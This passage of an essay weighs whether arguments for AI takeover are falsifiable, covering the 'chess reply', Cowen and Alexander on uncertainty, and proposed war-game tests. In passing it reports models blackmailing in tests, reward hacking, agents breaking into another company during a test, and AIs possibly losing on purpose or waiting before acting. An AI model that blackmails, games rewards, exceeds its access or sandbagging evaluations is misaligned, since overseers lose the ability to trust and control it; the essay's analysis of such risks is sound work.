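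The cookie example is persuasive because we know a lot about coworkers, and very few of them are poisoners. Nobody has comparable knowledge of AIs that could take over. In a reply titled *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. points out that no known model could take over or keep going without humans. If a model would gain nothing by trying, friendly and hostile models would both refrain, so it is hard to learn which kind we have by watching them refrain.

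One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay, in the copy posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the dangerous behaviour might not appear until AIs are very capable, and that logical arguments still count in the meantime. The same reader complained that when researchers do demonstrate such behaviour, people dismiss the experiment as artificial.

If proponents of this defence count blackmail in a test as evidence for alien motives, they must also count each model that has the same opportunity and doesn't take it as evidence against such motives. This evidence may be much weaker, because even a model with alien motives might seldom resort to blackmail.

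Evidence can also distinguish two theories only if they predict different things. People who warned about powerful, goal-directed AI made different predictions from people who thought such systems were impossible. They disagree much less about the near future with optimists who also expect powerful AI but think it will turn out well. Events in the next few years may therefore not show which side is right, which is equally a problem for both theories.

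The break-ins that AI companies disclosed in July 2026 illustrate this. Barnett and colleagues had written that the most plausible future risks are those with precedents in existing systems, such as *reward hacking*, in which an AI gets a high score in a way its developers didn't want. An agent that breaks into another company while trying to do well on a test fits this description. It also fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that developers don't get what they train for. The incidents therefore do little to settle the disagreement over alien motives.

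For the same reason, a successful prediction supports a theory only if rival theories would not have made the same prediction. Some people credit the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with foreseeing how today's models would misbehave. Another reader on the Forum disagreed, citing work from before the institute existed. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away from it, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

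The charge of unfalsifiability only partly applies to the chess reply. When the reply is used just to undercut a doubter's argument, it relies on the claim that stronger planners find things that weaker ones miss in the same situation. People have tested this claim in chess and cryptography, and the results could have refuted it. When the reply is used to forecast a takeover, it can become very hard to refute. If a doubter blocks one path, a proponent can say that the AI will find another, and if a capable AI does nothing alarming for ten years, the proponent can say that it is waiting.

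### Whether ignorance favours calm or alarm

The economist Tyler Cowen also thinks people cannot foresee AI's effects, but he draws a much calmer conclusion. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) observed that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea of what it would change. The press helped bring about the scientific revolution and also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely, and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

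Cowen also suspected that people talk themselves into pessimism because it is easier to describe destruction than how a complicated world holds together. This is almost the reverse of mukashi's complaint that nobody could give a believable story of how everyone dies. The two complaints are compatible, since Cowen meant that it is easy to say "boom!", and mukashi wanted the steps that lead up to it.

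Scott Alexander answered Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander couldn't tell what the strongest version of Cowen's case was, so he considered several.

Perhaps Cowen meant that things very rarely wipe out humanity, so we should start from a low probability. Alexander asked readers to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would be reassured to hear that no starship had ever killed us. An optimist about AI can say that humans have survived all of their hundred or so major inventions, while a pessimist can say that a more intelligent human species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, and the earlier one always died out. The pessimist's history is very rough, but the example shows that people have to justify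 a comparison before using it.

Or perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is only one of a great many possible futures. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, or they might have died long ago. If we treat a hundred such stories as equally likely, extinction seems to have about a 1% chance, and inventing another hundred would halve that. The number depends on how finely someone divides up the harmless futures, so it isn't evidence about aliens. Proponents who argue that good futures are only a small share of the possible ones have to avoid the same mistake.

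Alexander also considered the idea that a danger has zero probability until somebody proves it is real. He recalled that early in 2020 people treated the lack of evidence that the new coronavirus spread between humans as a reason to relax. This was an argument from ignorance, and since nobody had yet done the studies, such spread would almost certainly have gone undetected.

These are good objections, but Alexander didn't quote the part of Cowen's essay that best answers them. Cowen imagined someone asking whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land. He replied that people can't choose to stay where they are, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. They can face an uncertain future with the benefits of AI or one without them. This argument compares two risky options, so it doesn't simply infer safety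 from ignorance. But it requires a judgment about which option is riskier, and someone who is radically uncertain about the future isn't entitled to one. Cowen expected the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which is a long-term forecast about a radical technology.

Alexander's rule for total uncertainty doesn't work either. He wrote that someone who has no idea whether a statement is true should give it a probability of 50%. Someone with no idea whether AI will kill everyone, make everyone rich or change very little would have to give each outcome 50%, which adds up to 150%. Alexander didn't apply the rule to AI himself, and put the chance of extinction at 33% after thinking about it a lot. Yudkowsky and Soares say that even a 50% chance would be more than enough to justify an aggressive international response. That may well be right, but ignorance alone doesn't establish that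 the chance is 50%, or even 1%.

### Conditions for using the chess reply

People who make the chess reply can avoid most of these problems if they can supply four things:

1. evidence, independent of the forecast, that the agent is skilled at the relevant activity
2. evidence of what it is trying to achieve
3. evidence that there is room to do much better than humans at that activity
4. an observation, stated in advance, that would count against the forecast

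Any superintelligence is good at strategy by definition, but this isn't evidence that the AI somebody builds will be superintelligent. Skill at chess isn't enough evidence either. A better test would involve several sides with hidden intentions, as in the board game Diplomacy, where players negotiate alliances and often break them. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy online and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. That was some evidence of skill at bargaining with people, though the skill was far from superhuman.

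Evidence of the AI's aims matters only for the forecast. Someone who merely wants to undercut the no-path argument can leave those aims open, because they don't affect how reliably people can find the paths available to the AI. A forecaster needs evidence beyond the possibility that the AI's goals are strange. Tests can provide some, especially if the AI doesn't recognize them as tests or has nothing to gain by passing.

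Researchers can find out how far performance can rise above the human level by checking whether results keep improving as planners get stronger. After Joshi changed how Leela modelled its opponents, it won more games at queen odds the further it searched. If AIs became only slightly more persuasive than the best human negotiators and then stopped improving, despite large gains in other areas, a forecast that relied on persuasion would look much weaker.

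The advance observation could come from a war game in which a strong AI with few resources plays against people who have more resources and weaker AIs. Suppose a proponent is 80% confident that skill dominates, and expects the strong AI to win 90% of games if it does and half if it doesn't. The proponent's confidence should rise to over 99% if the strong AI wins nine games out of ten, and fall to about 18% if it wins only six.

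A proponent who gets the disappointing result may say that the AI lost on purpose. After Apollo's experiment nobody can rule this out, but the claim could excuse any result unless the proponent said before the first game how to tell whether a loss was deliberate.
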